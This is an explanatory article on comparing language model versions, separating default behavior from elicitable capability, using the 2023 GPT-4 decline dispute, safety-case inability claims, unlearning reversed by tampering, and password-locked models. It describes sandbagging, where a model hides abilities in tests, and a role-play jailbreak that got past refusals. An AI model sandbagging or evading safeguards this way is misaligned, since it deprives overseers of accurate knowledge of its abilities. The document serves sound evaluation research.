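# What an updated language model does by default and what it can be made to do: comparing two versions

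## What is compared when a language model is updated

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. Developers usually change a model after release by training it further, rewriting the instructions that go with it or connecting it to new tools, and they may or may not change its name. A version is one fixed, identifiable state of a model, also called a snapshot or checkpoint, and an update replaces one version with another.

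An update to a language model can change both how it answers ordinary prompts and the most that anyone can make it do. A firm that runs its customer service on the model will mostly care about the first change. A regulator who wants to know whether the model could help an amateur break into a power company's network has to measure the second, and testing with ordinary prompts is a poor way to do that.

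### What an update may change

Several stages of training produce the weights. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous amount of writing. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, to make it answer in a particular way or handle a particular kind of task. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Pre-training the largest models takes months, so developers do not repeat it, but they fine-tune cheaply and often, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an AI as Normal Technology essay from the 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 had declined.

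An update can also leave the weights alone. The developer may edit the system prompt, which is the standing text that the model receives before the user's first message. It may add or remove tools such as a search engine, or tighten safeguards such as filters that block certain requests. It may change the computation per answer, for instance how long the model reasons before it replies. Much of this sits in the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. (When a scaffold belongs to a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, people usually call it a harness.)

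Changes of this sort can be very noticeable. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the developer Anthropic, complained for weeks that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning made the interface look frozen. Users could still select high.
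- On March 26 it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn instead, and the assistant began to repeat itself and make odd choices of tool.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited most final responses to 100 words. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both models that Anthropic checked.

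Anthropic had undone all three by April 20. The model weights and the API (the interface through which other programs reach the model) stayed the same throughout, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), which relays the company's own account. If that account is right, a programmer who called the same models directly, with the effort set to high, would have seen no decline.

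An evaluator who records only a model's name has not recorded enough to repeat the test. A version has to include the weights and the settings that the developer ships with them. An evaluator trying to get more out of the version may change those settings, as long as they record the changes.

### Default behavior and elicitable capability

Default behavior is what a version does under ordinary prompting, with no special effort to improve its performance. Capability is harder to define. The usual starting point is the distinction cognitive scientists take from Noam Chomsky's 1965 work between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what shows on a given occasion. Performance can overstate or understate competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of one student who passes by cheating, without the knowledge, and another who has the knowledge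 but fails from anxiety. It adds that language model researchers almost always guard against mistaking good performance for competence, but seldom against mistaking poor performance for a lack of it. Safety evaluations need the opposite priority, because the more harmful error there is to take a poor score for a missing ability.

A language model can score below its ability because of the prompt's format, the length of the text or limits on the output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that has only been pre-trained taking a false-belief test, which checks whether it understands that other people can believe untrue things. The model may be unable to reply in the required format but still assign the higher probability to the correct ending.

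Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, so the models had abilities that did not show without it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt. They give these informal definitions because they know of no rigorous ones.

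Without the word "reasonable" in the definition, any model that can copy text would have almost any capability, because the prompt could contain the answers. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating single French words into English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability in question. The definition leaves intermediate cases, such as a prompt with a short grammar or three worked examples, to judgment.

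They also point out that the definition, which covers what someone could exploit by sending prompts through an API, leaves out abilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out. These abilities matter as soon as a user holds the weights or has permission to fine-tune, so an evaluator of a model whose weights anyone can download needs a broader notion of capability than this definition provides.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the claim that a capability is completely absent from the claims that it is partially or robustly present. Good responses to one reasonable prompt, across enough inputs, show that a model has a capability, but showing that it lacks the capability would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of. Greenblatt and colleagues describe a capability as hidden from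 a developer or auditor who does not know which prompt would bring it out.

Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a model can give, through prompting, tools, more computation or fine-tuning. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines it more strictly as a procedure that puts an upper bound on the performance a model might achieve in a given deployment. Evaluators would like to have such a bound, but the essay calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", so the word refers here to the effort, whether or not it succeeds.

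Redwood Research also distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. In the first, testers stand in for human adversaries who would modify or prompt the model for a harmful task, and the question is whether the testers have at least as much labor and skill as those adversaries. The second is to address the possibility that the model might perform worse in the test than it would in use. The main worry there is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability in an evaluation to hide that ability.

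Finally, elicitable capability is the best performance on a task that elicitation could reach within a stated budget of person-hours, computation, data and access. It is wider than possession because elicitation may use tools and fine-tuning. The budget needs a limit for much the same reason that prompts need to be reasonable. Greenblatt and colleagues note that very large fine-tuning runs can teach a model new capabilities. Without a limit, elicitable capability would start to include abilities that this version lacks but someone could train into it.

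### Two scores, and why one of them is a low estimate

D(v) is the score of version v under ordinary prompting, and E(v, b) is the best score an evaluator reached on unseen tasks with elicitation budget b. Both might be percentages of tasks solved. If v1 is the old version and v2 the new one, the default score changes by D(v2) − D(v1), and the elicited score at the same budget changes by E(v2, b) − E(v1, b).

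D(v) is fairly simple to measure once the evaluator has fixed what counts as ordinary prompting, but a single average can hide different kinds of change. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a made-up model that solves nine out of ten tasks on each of four attempts. If it later solves six tasks on every attempt and the rest on none, its pass rate drops because it can no longer solve some tasks. If it instead solves the same nine tasks, but each only on some of the four attempts, its pass rate also drops, even though it can still do everything it could do before.

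E(v, b) has a different weakness. Let s(v, p) be the score that version v would average on tasks of this kind under elicitation procedure p, where a procedure is some combination of prompt, scaffold, tools and fine-tuning. Elicitable capability is the highest s(v, p) among all the procedures that fit within b. No evaluator tries them all. The evaluator tries some, chooses the one that does best on practice tasks, call it p\*, and runs it on tasks that played no part in the choice. Apart from chance variation in that last test, then:

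E(v, b) ≈ s(v, p\*) ≤ the highest s(v, p) within budget b

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator could build any one of 24 combinations of prompt and scaffold but has time to try only six. The best of the six solves 41% of the unseen tasks, while the best of the other eighteen would have solved 58%. The elicited score is therefore 41% and the elicitable capability is 58%, but the evaluator can't detect the 17-point gap from the results. The score is taken on unseen tasks because the winner's lead on the practice tasks is partly due to luck, so its practice score would overstate the model's capability.

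The 17 points are an example of an elicitation gap, the difference between the performance measured so far and what further elicitation could reach. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) attribute such gaps to evaluators who did not try hard enough and to models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. They assume there are no other causes, and they considered sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024.

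The gap can also grow after the evaluation ends. METR (2024), an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own, advises evaluators to add a safety margin for later enhancements when they estimate a model's capabilities. These enhancements may come from the developer before the next round of tests, or from malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights.

### Four combinations

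Default behavior and elicitable capability can each change or stay the same, which gives four combinations. The examples are illustrations from everyday use.

| Default score D | Elicitable capability | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The developer gives a chatbot a friendlier greeting. It solves the same homework problems as before, with or without help. |
| Changed | Unchanged | A programming assistant now reasons for less time by default and makes more mistakes. A user who selects the old setting gets the old quality back. |
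| Unchanged | Changed | Two versions translate a menu equally well. With a legal dictionary and several rounds of revision, only the new one can produce a usable contract. |
| Changed | Changed | A newly trained version writes better first drafts and, given tools, completes longer projects than its predecessor could. |

"Changed" can mean increased or decreased, and a model's default score and its elicitable capability need not change together. A developer could train a stronger model and also train it to decline more requests. Its default score on those requests would then fall while its elicitable capability rose.

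An evaluator cannot be sure which row applies, because D can be measured directly but elicitable capability can be estimated only through E, which may be too low by an unknown amount for either version. Knowing the kind of update does not remove this uncertainty. AI as Normal Technology argued in 2023 that capabilities can be expected to stay largely the same between updates while behavior varies, since pre-training happens once. That is a sensible first guess after light fine-tuning, but a much weaker one after a great deal of further training.

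### Safety cases and inability claims

The third row of the table, where ordinary answers look the same but the reachable maximum has moved, matters most to people who have to argue that a model is safe. Several industries make such arguments in a document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. A safety case includes objectives (for example, keeping a risk below some level), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and stresses that a safety case accompanies a system from the start of development until its retirement.

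The simplest safety argument for an AI model is that it cannot do the harm in question. Goemans and colleagues put this as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". They distinguish it from an argument from control, that existing safeguards prevent X, and an argument from trustworthiness, that the model could do X but consistently behaves well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sort of argument as part of Google DeepMind's approach to misuse.

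X depends on a threat model, which describes who might misuse a model or how it might cause harm, and with what access, skill and resources. Goemans and colleagues build theirs from an actor, a route to harm and a target. In their example, a person with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. They ask whether the model raises that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and they use an apprentice's performance on test tasks as the threshold.

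An inability claim is the statement in a safety argument that a model cannot do a dangerous task well enough to matter, whatever help it gets from the people or conditions in the threat model. The claim therefore concerns elicitable capability, at a budget at least as large as the one in the threat model. D(v) is not relevant, because an attacker has no reason to stop at ordinary prompting. Default behavior bears more on arguments from trustworthiness.

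E(v, b) is evidence for the inability claim, but it can mislead. In the earlier example, the evaluator measured 41% when 58% was within reach. If the threshold for concern is 70%, the claim is true despite the low estimate. If the threshold is 50%, the claim is false even though the measured score is below the threshold. Whether the evidence suffices depends on how far E lies below the threshold, how large the elicitation gap might be, and whether the evaluator's budget matched the adversary's. Shah and colleagues warn that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer's own testers. Goemans and colleagues would accept limited elicitation for unsophisticated actors. They add that nation states are a harder case because they may hold private training data that no evaluator has, and that a cautiously low threshold can partly compensate for this.

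An update can take a model outside the scope of its safety case. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the scope specifies the model's architecture, training process, safeguards and who has access, so a safety case for v1 does not cover a v2 that differs in any of these. The evidence needs a version label too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists version tracking of evidence among the requirements for safety cases that keep up with a changing system, and reports that common standards and reliable automation for this do not yet exist.

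## A drop in default answers: GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, computer scientists at Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley, released a study that seemed to show GPT-4 had become much worse within three months. OpenAI had launched GPT-4 that March and offered both the March and June versions through its API, so the researchers could ask both the same questions. In one test the model had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version answered 97.6% correctly and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

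Many users already believed that GPT-4 had declined. According to one rumor, which OpenAI denied, the company had made it worse to save on computing costs. Some headlines presented the study as confirmation, but the researchers made no such claim. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. On July 20, OpenAI said that most metrics had improved but conceded that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

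The paper later appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, according to Price's notice of the same title, *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2024). Both versions of GPT-4 are long out of date, but the case is still worth studying because the researchers published their questions and the models' answers, so readers can trace why the scores changed on each task.

### A test on which every correct answer was yes

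All 500 numbers in the first test were prime, so a program that always printed "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always printed "no" would have scored 0%, though neither can identify primes. If a model is guessing, and its usual guess changes from yes to no between versions, its score on such a test will drop sharply even if its ability hasn't changed.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in their reply for AI as Normal Technology that this had happened. They gave the models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the same range as the original test numbers. Each was the product of two primes, neither below 30, so that a model could not spot a composite by a shortcut such as checking its last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5, the older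 model, had moved in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task.

Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that the fine-tuning data after March might have contained fewer primes and more composites, which would have shifted the default answer. This was speculation, since OpenAI did not discuss how it trained its models.

Narayanan and Kapoor added that fine-tuning can suppress an ability as well as bring one out. They found that all the study's results were consistent with a change in behavior and that none suggested a loss of capability.

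### How the choice of composites changed the result

Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised and expanded their evaluation in August 2023. The new test had 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy on it fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, a drop of about 33 percentage points, compared with 95 on the first test.

A model that gives the same answer every time scores 50% on a balanced test. The June version called almost every number composite, so its 51.1% is about what Narayanan and Kapoor's account predicts. The March version's 84.0% is harder to explain this way, because a model that nearly always guesses "prime" should also score about 50%. If the March version recognized primes about as well as it had in the first test, it got roughly 488 of the 500 primes right and must have classified about 352 of the 500 composites, or 70%, correctly. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor had seen the same version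 call nearly every composite prime.

Most of this conflict probably comes from the choice of composites. The revised test drew from all composites, most of which are easy to recognize. Between 1,000 and 20,000, about 67% end in an even digit or a 5, and only about 5% have no factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor had tested the models only on numbers from that hard 5%.

Suppose a model looked only at the last digit, and called a number composite if that digit was even or a 5 and prime otherwise. It would get every prime right and about 67% of the composites, so its accuracy on the revised test would be:

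(100% + 67%) / 2 ≈ 84%

This is almost exactly the March version's score. The same rule would call all 500 of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites prime, so one simple shortcut would produce both results.

The examples in the revised paper suggest that the March version worked this way, though the match in totals does not prove it. The model correctly rejected 16,450 as prime because the number ends in 0, and 9,175 because it is divisible by 5. It wrongly claimed that dividing 4,323 by 3 leaves a remainder, when the result is exactly 1,441. Sorting the published March answers by each number's smallest factor would further test the explanation.

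If the explanation is right, both sides were partly right. The March version could tell easy composites from primes, and the June version had stopped doing so by default. Neither version could tell hard composites from primes with the researchers' prompt.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as doing the calculation. When asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March version worked out that its square root is about 141.4, listed the 33 odd primes up to 139, stated that none of them divides 19,997, and concluded that the number is prime. Chen and colleagues presented this as correct reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the model had listed the checks without carrying them out. They would have accepted a written remainder for each division as clear evidence of reasoning, and they considered it a gray area if a model went through the primes one at a time but only asserted that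 each does not divide the number. Chen and colleagues report that a second attempt at 19,997 did go through the primes individually. When a number is prime, though, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model did the divisions, because it could have guessed.

### When the model stops following the instruction to show its work

The prompt in these tests asked the model to think step by step before answering. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting, and it often helps because the model can use its earlier steps when it writes the later ones. Chen and colleagues ran the test with and without this request, and did the same with a second task, which asked how many "happy numbers" lie in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 leads to 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 leads to 1 + 0 = 1.

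| Task and GPT-4 version | Accuracy without the request for steps | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, March | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| Primes, June | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers, March | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| Happy numbers, June | 32.0% | 35.2% |

On the prime test, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the March version's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points and the June version's by 0.1. The June version had mostly stopped writing any steps. Its average answer on the prime test was 3.9 characters long, about the length of "[No]", compared with 638.3 characters in March. On happy numbers, the average fell from 2,163.5 characters to 10.

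Narayanan and Kapoor also found the steps missing on the prime test, but they thought this made little difference because the models did not carry out the algorithm even when they wrote steps. Their argument is weaker for happy numbers, which were not part of the version of the study they criticized. The correct count ranged from 0 to 4, and always answering "1" would have been right only about a third of the time, so the March version could not have reached 83.6% by repeating one answer. It could do this task with a reasonable prompt, so it had the capability in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense of the word.

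The June version answered "1" to roughly three quarters of the happy-number questions, and its score of 35.2% is close to what that habit alone would produce. Because this score reflects answers given without written steps, the fair comparison is with the March version when it wasn't asked for steps. In that comparison, the June version was slightly ahead, at 32.0% to 27.0%. How well the June version would have counted if made to write out the steps is unknown.

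GPT-3.5 changed in the other direction over the same months. Asking it to work in steps lowered its happy-number score by 1.6 points in March but raised it by 20.6 points in June. Some of its June answers hit the length limit before reaching a result, and the test counted these as failures. A prompt that helps one version can evidently do nothing for the next, so an evaluator who reuses the old version's best prompt may give the new version much less help than the old one got.

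Chen and colleagues saw worse instruction-following as a common factor behind many of the changes, and they tested it separately. The largest drop in that test was on a task that asked for a yes or no in square brackets, where compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version put its answer in brackets but wrote "[Yes]" where the researchers expected "[yes]", and the scoring counted the capital letter as a failure. Other drops are harder to attribute to scoring. When the researchers told the model not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" in reply to offensive questions, it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June.

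Refusals can lower a score in a similar way. On a survey of political and social opinions, GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. In the paper's example, the March version chose one of the options and the June version replied that it had no personal opinions. The update is unlikely to have removed the model's ability to pick an option from a list.

GPT-4 also directly answered fewer of 100 sensitive questions in June (5%) than in March (21%). The researchers then put each question inside a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals. This one told a story in which the model played an amoral chatbot. With the jailbreak, the March version answered 78% of the questions and the June version answered 31%. The update had made the model harder to manipulate, but the June version still answered about six times as many questions with the jailbreak as without it. These figures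 count direct answers and don't measure their quality.

### Correct code with extra text around it

The programming test used 50 "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises with an automatic judge. The researchers told the model to generate only code and sent its whole answer to the judge. The share of answers that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

The June version had started to put a line of formatting marks before and after its code, the kind that makes a chat window display text as code. The judge tried to run these marks as part of the program and rejected it. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the first version of the study never checked whether the code itself was correct. The revised paper did so by removing the surrounding text and submitting the answers again:

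| Version | Passed as written | Passed after removing non-code text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

When the formatting is removed, GPT-4's apparent decline of 42 points becomes a gain of 18. The gain is 9 problems out of 50, so some of it could be luck, but there is no sign in the data that the June version was worse at solving these problems.

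Both ways of scoring are useful. Software that passed GPT-4's output directly to another program would have broken in June, and Chen and colleagues point out that such a fault can be hard to find inside a larger system. Someone who wanted working code for a harmful purpose, however, would delete the extra lines. Evaluators call a failure like this spurious when a small, general fix removes it, and a spurious failure can't support a claim that the model is unable to do the task.

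### A scaffold that suited the June version better

The update also produced a large apparent improvement. Chen and colleagues tested the models inside a ready-made scaffold from LangChain, a popular framework for building programs around language models. The scaffold let the models search Wikipedia to answer questions that require combining facts from several passages. The share of GPT-4's answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, while GPT-3.5's share fell from 22.8% to 14.0%.

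GPT-4 was almost certainly better at this in March than its 1.2% score suggests. The scaffold required every reply to name an action and then give text, and it returned an error message when a reply did not fit this pattern. In one example from the paper, the March version was asked whether two politicians were Democrats or Republicans. It correctly found that both were Democrats but wrote the answer as an ordinary sentence. The scaffold could not read the sentence and reported an error, so the test recorded a failure.

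A poor fit between the scaffold and the March version therefore explains part of the rise, and possibly nearly all of it. The average length of GPT-4's output on this task fell from 157.4 characters to 30, which is consistent with many of the March results being error messages with whole sentences attached. The researchers did not repair the format and rescore the March answers, as they had done for the code, so we don't know how much of the 36.6-point rise would remain. An evaluator could have found out by rewriting the scaffold to accept ordinary sentences, or by giving each version a scaffold whose instructions it reliably followed.

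The March version may have had much the same research ability as the updated version, even though that particular scaffold did not elicit it. An evaluator worried about dangerous abilities who had only the scaffolded scores could easily misread them as showing that the update had created the ability and that the March version had been safe because it lacked it.

### Smaller changes and ordinary randomness

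On questions from the United States medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4.5 points, from 86.6%. None of the explanations above obviously accounts for this, although in the example the paper prints, the June version again skipped the steps the prompt asked for. Between the versions, 12.2% of the answers changed, which is well above the fall in accuracy, so the researchers concluded that the June version had corrected some old errors and made new ones.

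Some answers would change without any update, because language models generate text partly at random. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 by running each version twice on the opinion survey. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. About 27% of answers differed between the March and June versions, far more than chance variation would produce. This check requires one extra run of each version, and without it an evaluator cannot tell how many of the changed answers the update caused.

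### A test that could have settled the question

Chen and colleagues mostly gave both versions the same fixed prompt for each task. They tried to get more than the default answers only with the request for step-by-step reasoning and the jailbreak, both standard prompts that they did not adapt to either version. Narayanan and Kapoor changed the numbers in the prime test but reported no attempt to get better answers from either version. METR ran agent tests on the same GPT-4 snapshots, but on other tasks.

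So the data do not establish whether GPT-4 lost any mathematical ability between March and June. Nobody got the June version to count happy numbers correctly or to carry out a full check for primes, which would have shown that it kept those abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had a good general reason to expect the abilities to survive, because OpenAI would not have repeated the pre-training. But they also accepted that fine-tuning can suppress abilities. Only a test can show how deeply it has suppressed a particular ability and what it would take to restore it.

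A decisive test of the prime-number claim would have needed different numbers and much more effort on the prompts. It could have used 500 primes and 500 composites with no factor below 30, so that always giving the same answer and using the last-digit rule would both score about 50%. An evaluator would use some of the numbers for practice and the rest for the final score.

Dividing a number up to 20,000 by the 34 primes up to 139 is enough to show whether it is prime. Testers could prompt the model to write out all 34 remainders and include a few worked examples. If the June version still replied with one word, a simple scaffold could send one division per message and return the results to the model at the end. A script could then check every remainder, which would also show whether the model was calculating or only appearing to. Giving the model a calculator would have to be a separate condition,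 because the calculator would do the divisions.

The evaluator would spend the same number of hours and queries on each version and use the practice numbers to choose the best prompt for each. If the June version's best score then came close to the March version's, and both were well above 50%, the update would have changed only the default on this task. If both stayed near 50%, neither version would have shown the ability within that budget, so there would be no demonstrated ability to lose. If the June version stayed far behind, that would be evidence of a loss, though further elicitation, including fine-tuning where OpenAI allowed it, might still have closed the gap.

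The happy-number task would have been an even better test, because the March version's score of 83.6% set a clear target for the June version. All of this required access to both versions. According to AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months in 2023, so an evaluator had to finish the work on the March version before the company withdrew it.

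## Why unchanged default answers do not support a claim of inability

The large fall in default scores in the GPT-4 study didn't prove that the model had lost any ability, and unchanged default scores don't prove that a model has gained none. Suppose a developer has good evidence that v1 cannot help an amateur break into a power company's network. It trains v2, gets the same low score on the same ordinary prompts, and copies the old inability claim into the new safety case. The low score may accurately describe what v2 does by default, but it doesn't show that v2 can't be made to help.

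### One procedure out of many

Let P be the set of elicitation procedures open to the people in the threat model, and T the score at which the ability becomes dangerous. With s(v, p) as the average score of version v under procedure p, the inability claim for the new version is:

s(v2, p) < T for every p in P

An unchanged default result concerns only ordinary prompting, which we can call p0:

s(v2, p0) ≈ s(v1, p0)

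A claim of inability is false if any procedure in P reaches T. A default score that reaches T is therefore enough to refute the claim, but a lower score shows only that the default procedure failed, and another procedure in P might still reach T.

To carry the claim over from v1, the developer needs two more premises. The first is that v1 stayed below T, with some margin, under every procedure in P, which the old safety case may have shown. The second is that the update did not raise the score under any of these procedures by much more than it raised the default score. Default answers cannot test the second premise, because they all come from p0. It has also proved false in practice. On the happy-number task, GPT-3.5 gained nothing from a request for written steps in March 2023 but gained a great deal from the same request in June.

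Trying more prompts helps, but no one can try them all, because there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. As Che, Casper and colleagues point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), the worst behavior an evaluator finds by prompting is only a lower bound on the worst the model could produce. In practice, the developer has to argue that its own search was at least as good as an adversary's would be.

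### Two purposes of elicitation

Redwood Research uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for this kind of search, in which testers stand in for human adversaries. In the essay's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled, so if the contractors fail, the terrorists probably would too. The argument doesn't extend to a model whose weights are public, because no team can match the whole machine learning research community or account for the methods it has yet to invent.

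The essay's name for the other purpose, guarding against a model that does worse in the test than in use, is generalization-bounding elicitation. It lists three reasons for such underperformance:

- It may be sandbagging.
- It may retain an aversion to harmful tasks.
- It may imitate how a human would approach the task when another approach would suit it better.

A developer can partly address this by testing a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but is not trained to refuse harmful requests. Redwood Research expects such training to remove habits that appear across many tasks, such as refusal. Sandbagging on a few strategically important tasks might never come up during that training, so it would survive. The developer would then have to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task or find separate evidence that sandbagging is unlikely, for example that the model cannot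 work out how to sandbag.

Default prompts do not show what an attacker could get v2 to do, because an attacker can try other methods. They also do not show whether v2 is hiding an ability, because a more capable v2 that had learned to underperform in tests could match v1's score exactly. These two questions need separate evidence. A large, skilled team that only writes prompts may outdo any real attacker and still miss an ability that the model withholds in tests. Fine-tuning on isolated test questions may remove the withholding but still reveal little about what an attacker with a better scaffold could achieve.

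### Zero out of 300

Default tests of dangerous abilities often give scores at or near zero. In a hypothetical case, both versions score 0 out of 300 on a set of network intrusion tasks. If the true success rate is r, the chance of no successes in 300 independent attempts is (1 − r)^300. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 0.99%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

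The bound applies to single attempts at tasks like these, using ordinary prompts. With a good scaffold, v1 might solve 2% of the same tasks and v2 might solve 30%, and both would still score zero by default. This is a floor effect, in which both default scores are at the bottom of the scale and so cannot reflect a difference in ability. A test with 3,000 tasks would lower the bound to about 0.1% but would be no better at detecting that difference.

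Che and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with public weights, and applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. They tested the results on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering, meaning changes to the model's weights or to its internal signals as it runs. The table shows results for the original model and three of the eight unlearning methods.

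| Variant | Default score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearned by ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Unlearned by RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearned by TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

If the TAR variant were v1 and the ELM variant v2, the default score would have fallen by 4 points while the score after tampering rose by 35. Evaluators who go beyond default prompts but stop at prompting would underestimate the RR variant. The best of five prompt attacks raised its score by 2 points, while tampering raised it by 40. The TAR variant resisted tampering more strongly, but it often struggled to write fluently at all.

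### How much an unchanged result should count

Unchanged default answers are still evidence of a kind, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much they should count. All the numbers in this example are assumptions. Before testing, an evaluator thinks there is a 0.30 probability that the update raised elicitable capability by an amount that matters. If it did, the default answers will look unchanged with probability 0.80, because of floor effects, refusals or a short default reasoning time. If it did not, they will look unchanged with probability 0.95, since defaults sometimes shift for unrelated reasons. After an unchanged result, the probability of a rise is:

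(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.240 / 0.905 ≈ 0.27

The unchanged result lowers the evaluator's probability that capability has risen only from 30% to 27%, because that result was likely whether or not capability had risen. To bring the probability down to 5%, the default test would have to show no change in only about 12% of the cases where capability had risen. Few default tests of dangerous abilities are likely to be that sensitive, and adding more tasks of the same kind does not help if the model fails or refuses all of them.

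The 0.80 is the figure most open to dispute. It depends on how often a model has an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal, which researchers have studied mostly by deliberately building models with hidden abilities.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) wanted to know when fine-tuning brings out an ability that prompting does not. Few natural examples were known, so they made password-locked models, which have a hidden ability of known size. For each task they used a strong model, with about 7 billion weights, and a weaker one, usually with about 1 billion. They trained the strong model to imitate the weak one's answers whenever the password was missing. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the training examples without the password had a different sentence in its place, so the model had to learn the actual password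 instead of reacting to any extra text.

The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they had the model's score with the password, whereas an evaluator of an ordinary model never knows this. They first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, which are example problems with good answers.

| Task | Number of problems | Recovery by fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
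|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Most of the hidden performance, often from one demonstration |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Most of the hidden performance, often from one demonstration |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | Large gains from few demonstrations, but well short of the score with the password |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 15,439 | Most of the hidden performance, after a few hundred demonstrations |

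Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more examples because a single letter carries less information than a full written answer and is easier to memorize. The strong model had learned to critique code through reinforcement learning and had become better than it could have by copying the reference critiques. Using the strong model's own critiques as demonstrations closed nearly all of the gap, but an evaluator could not have done this because they would not have had those critiques.

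The quality of the demonstrations mattered on the other tasks too. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's level but often left them far below their own hidden level, no matter how many answers the researchers used. The researchers note that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. When comparing two versions, v1's answers are the easiest demonstrations to get, but if v2 is fine-tuned on them, its elicited score may end up closer to v1's ability than to its own.

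Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked other subjects, even when each had its own password, but results varied on MMLU. This is encouraging for evaluators who can write good answers to only some kinds of question.

Sometimes nobody can write good answers, but a person or program can still recognize them. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The training recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely solved a problem, which left few correct answers to reward. When the locked model imitated random text, there were no correct answers to reward and the method failed, as the researchers had expected.

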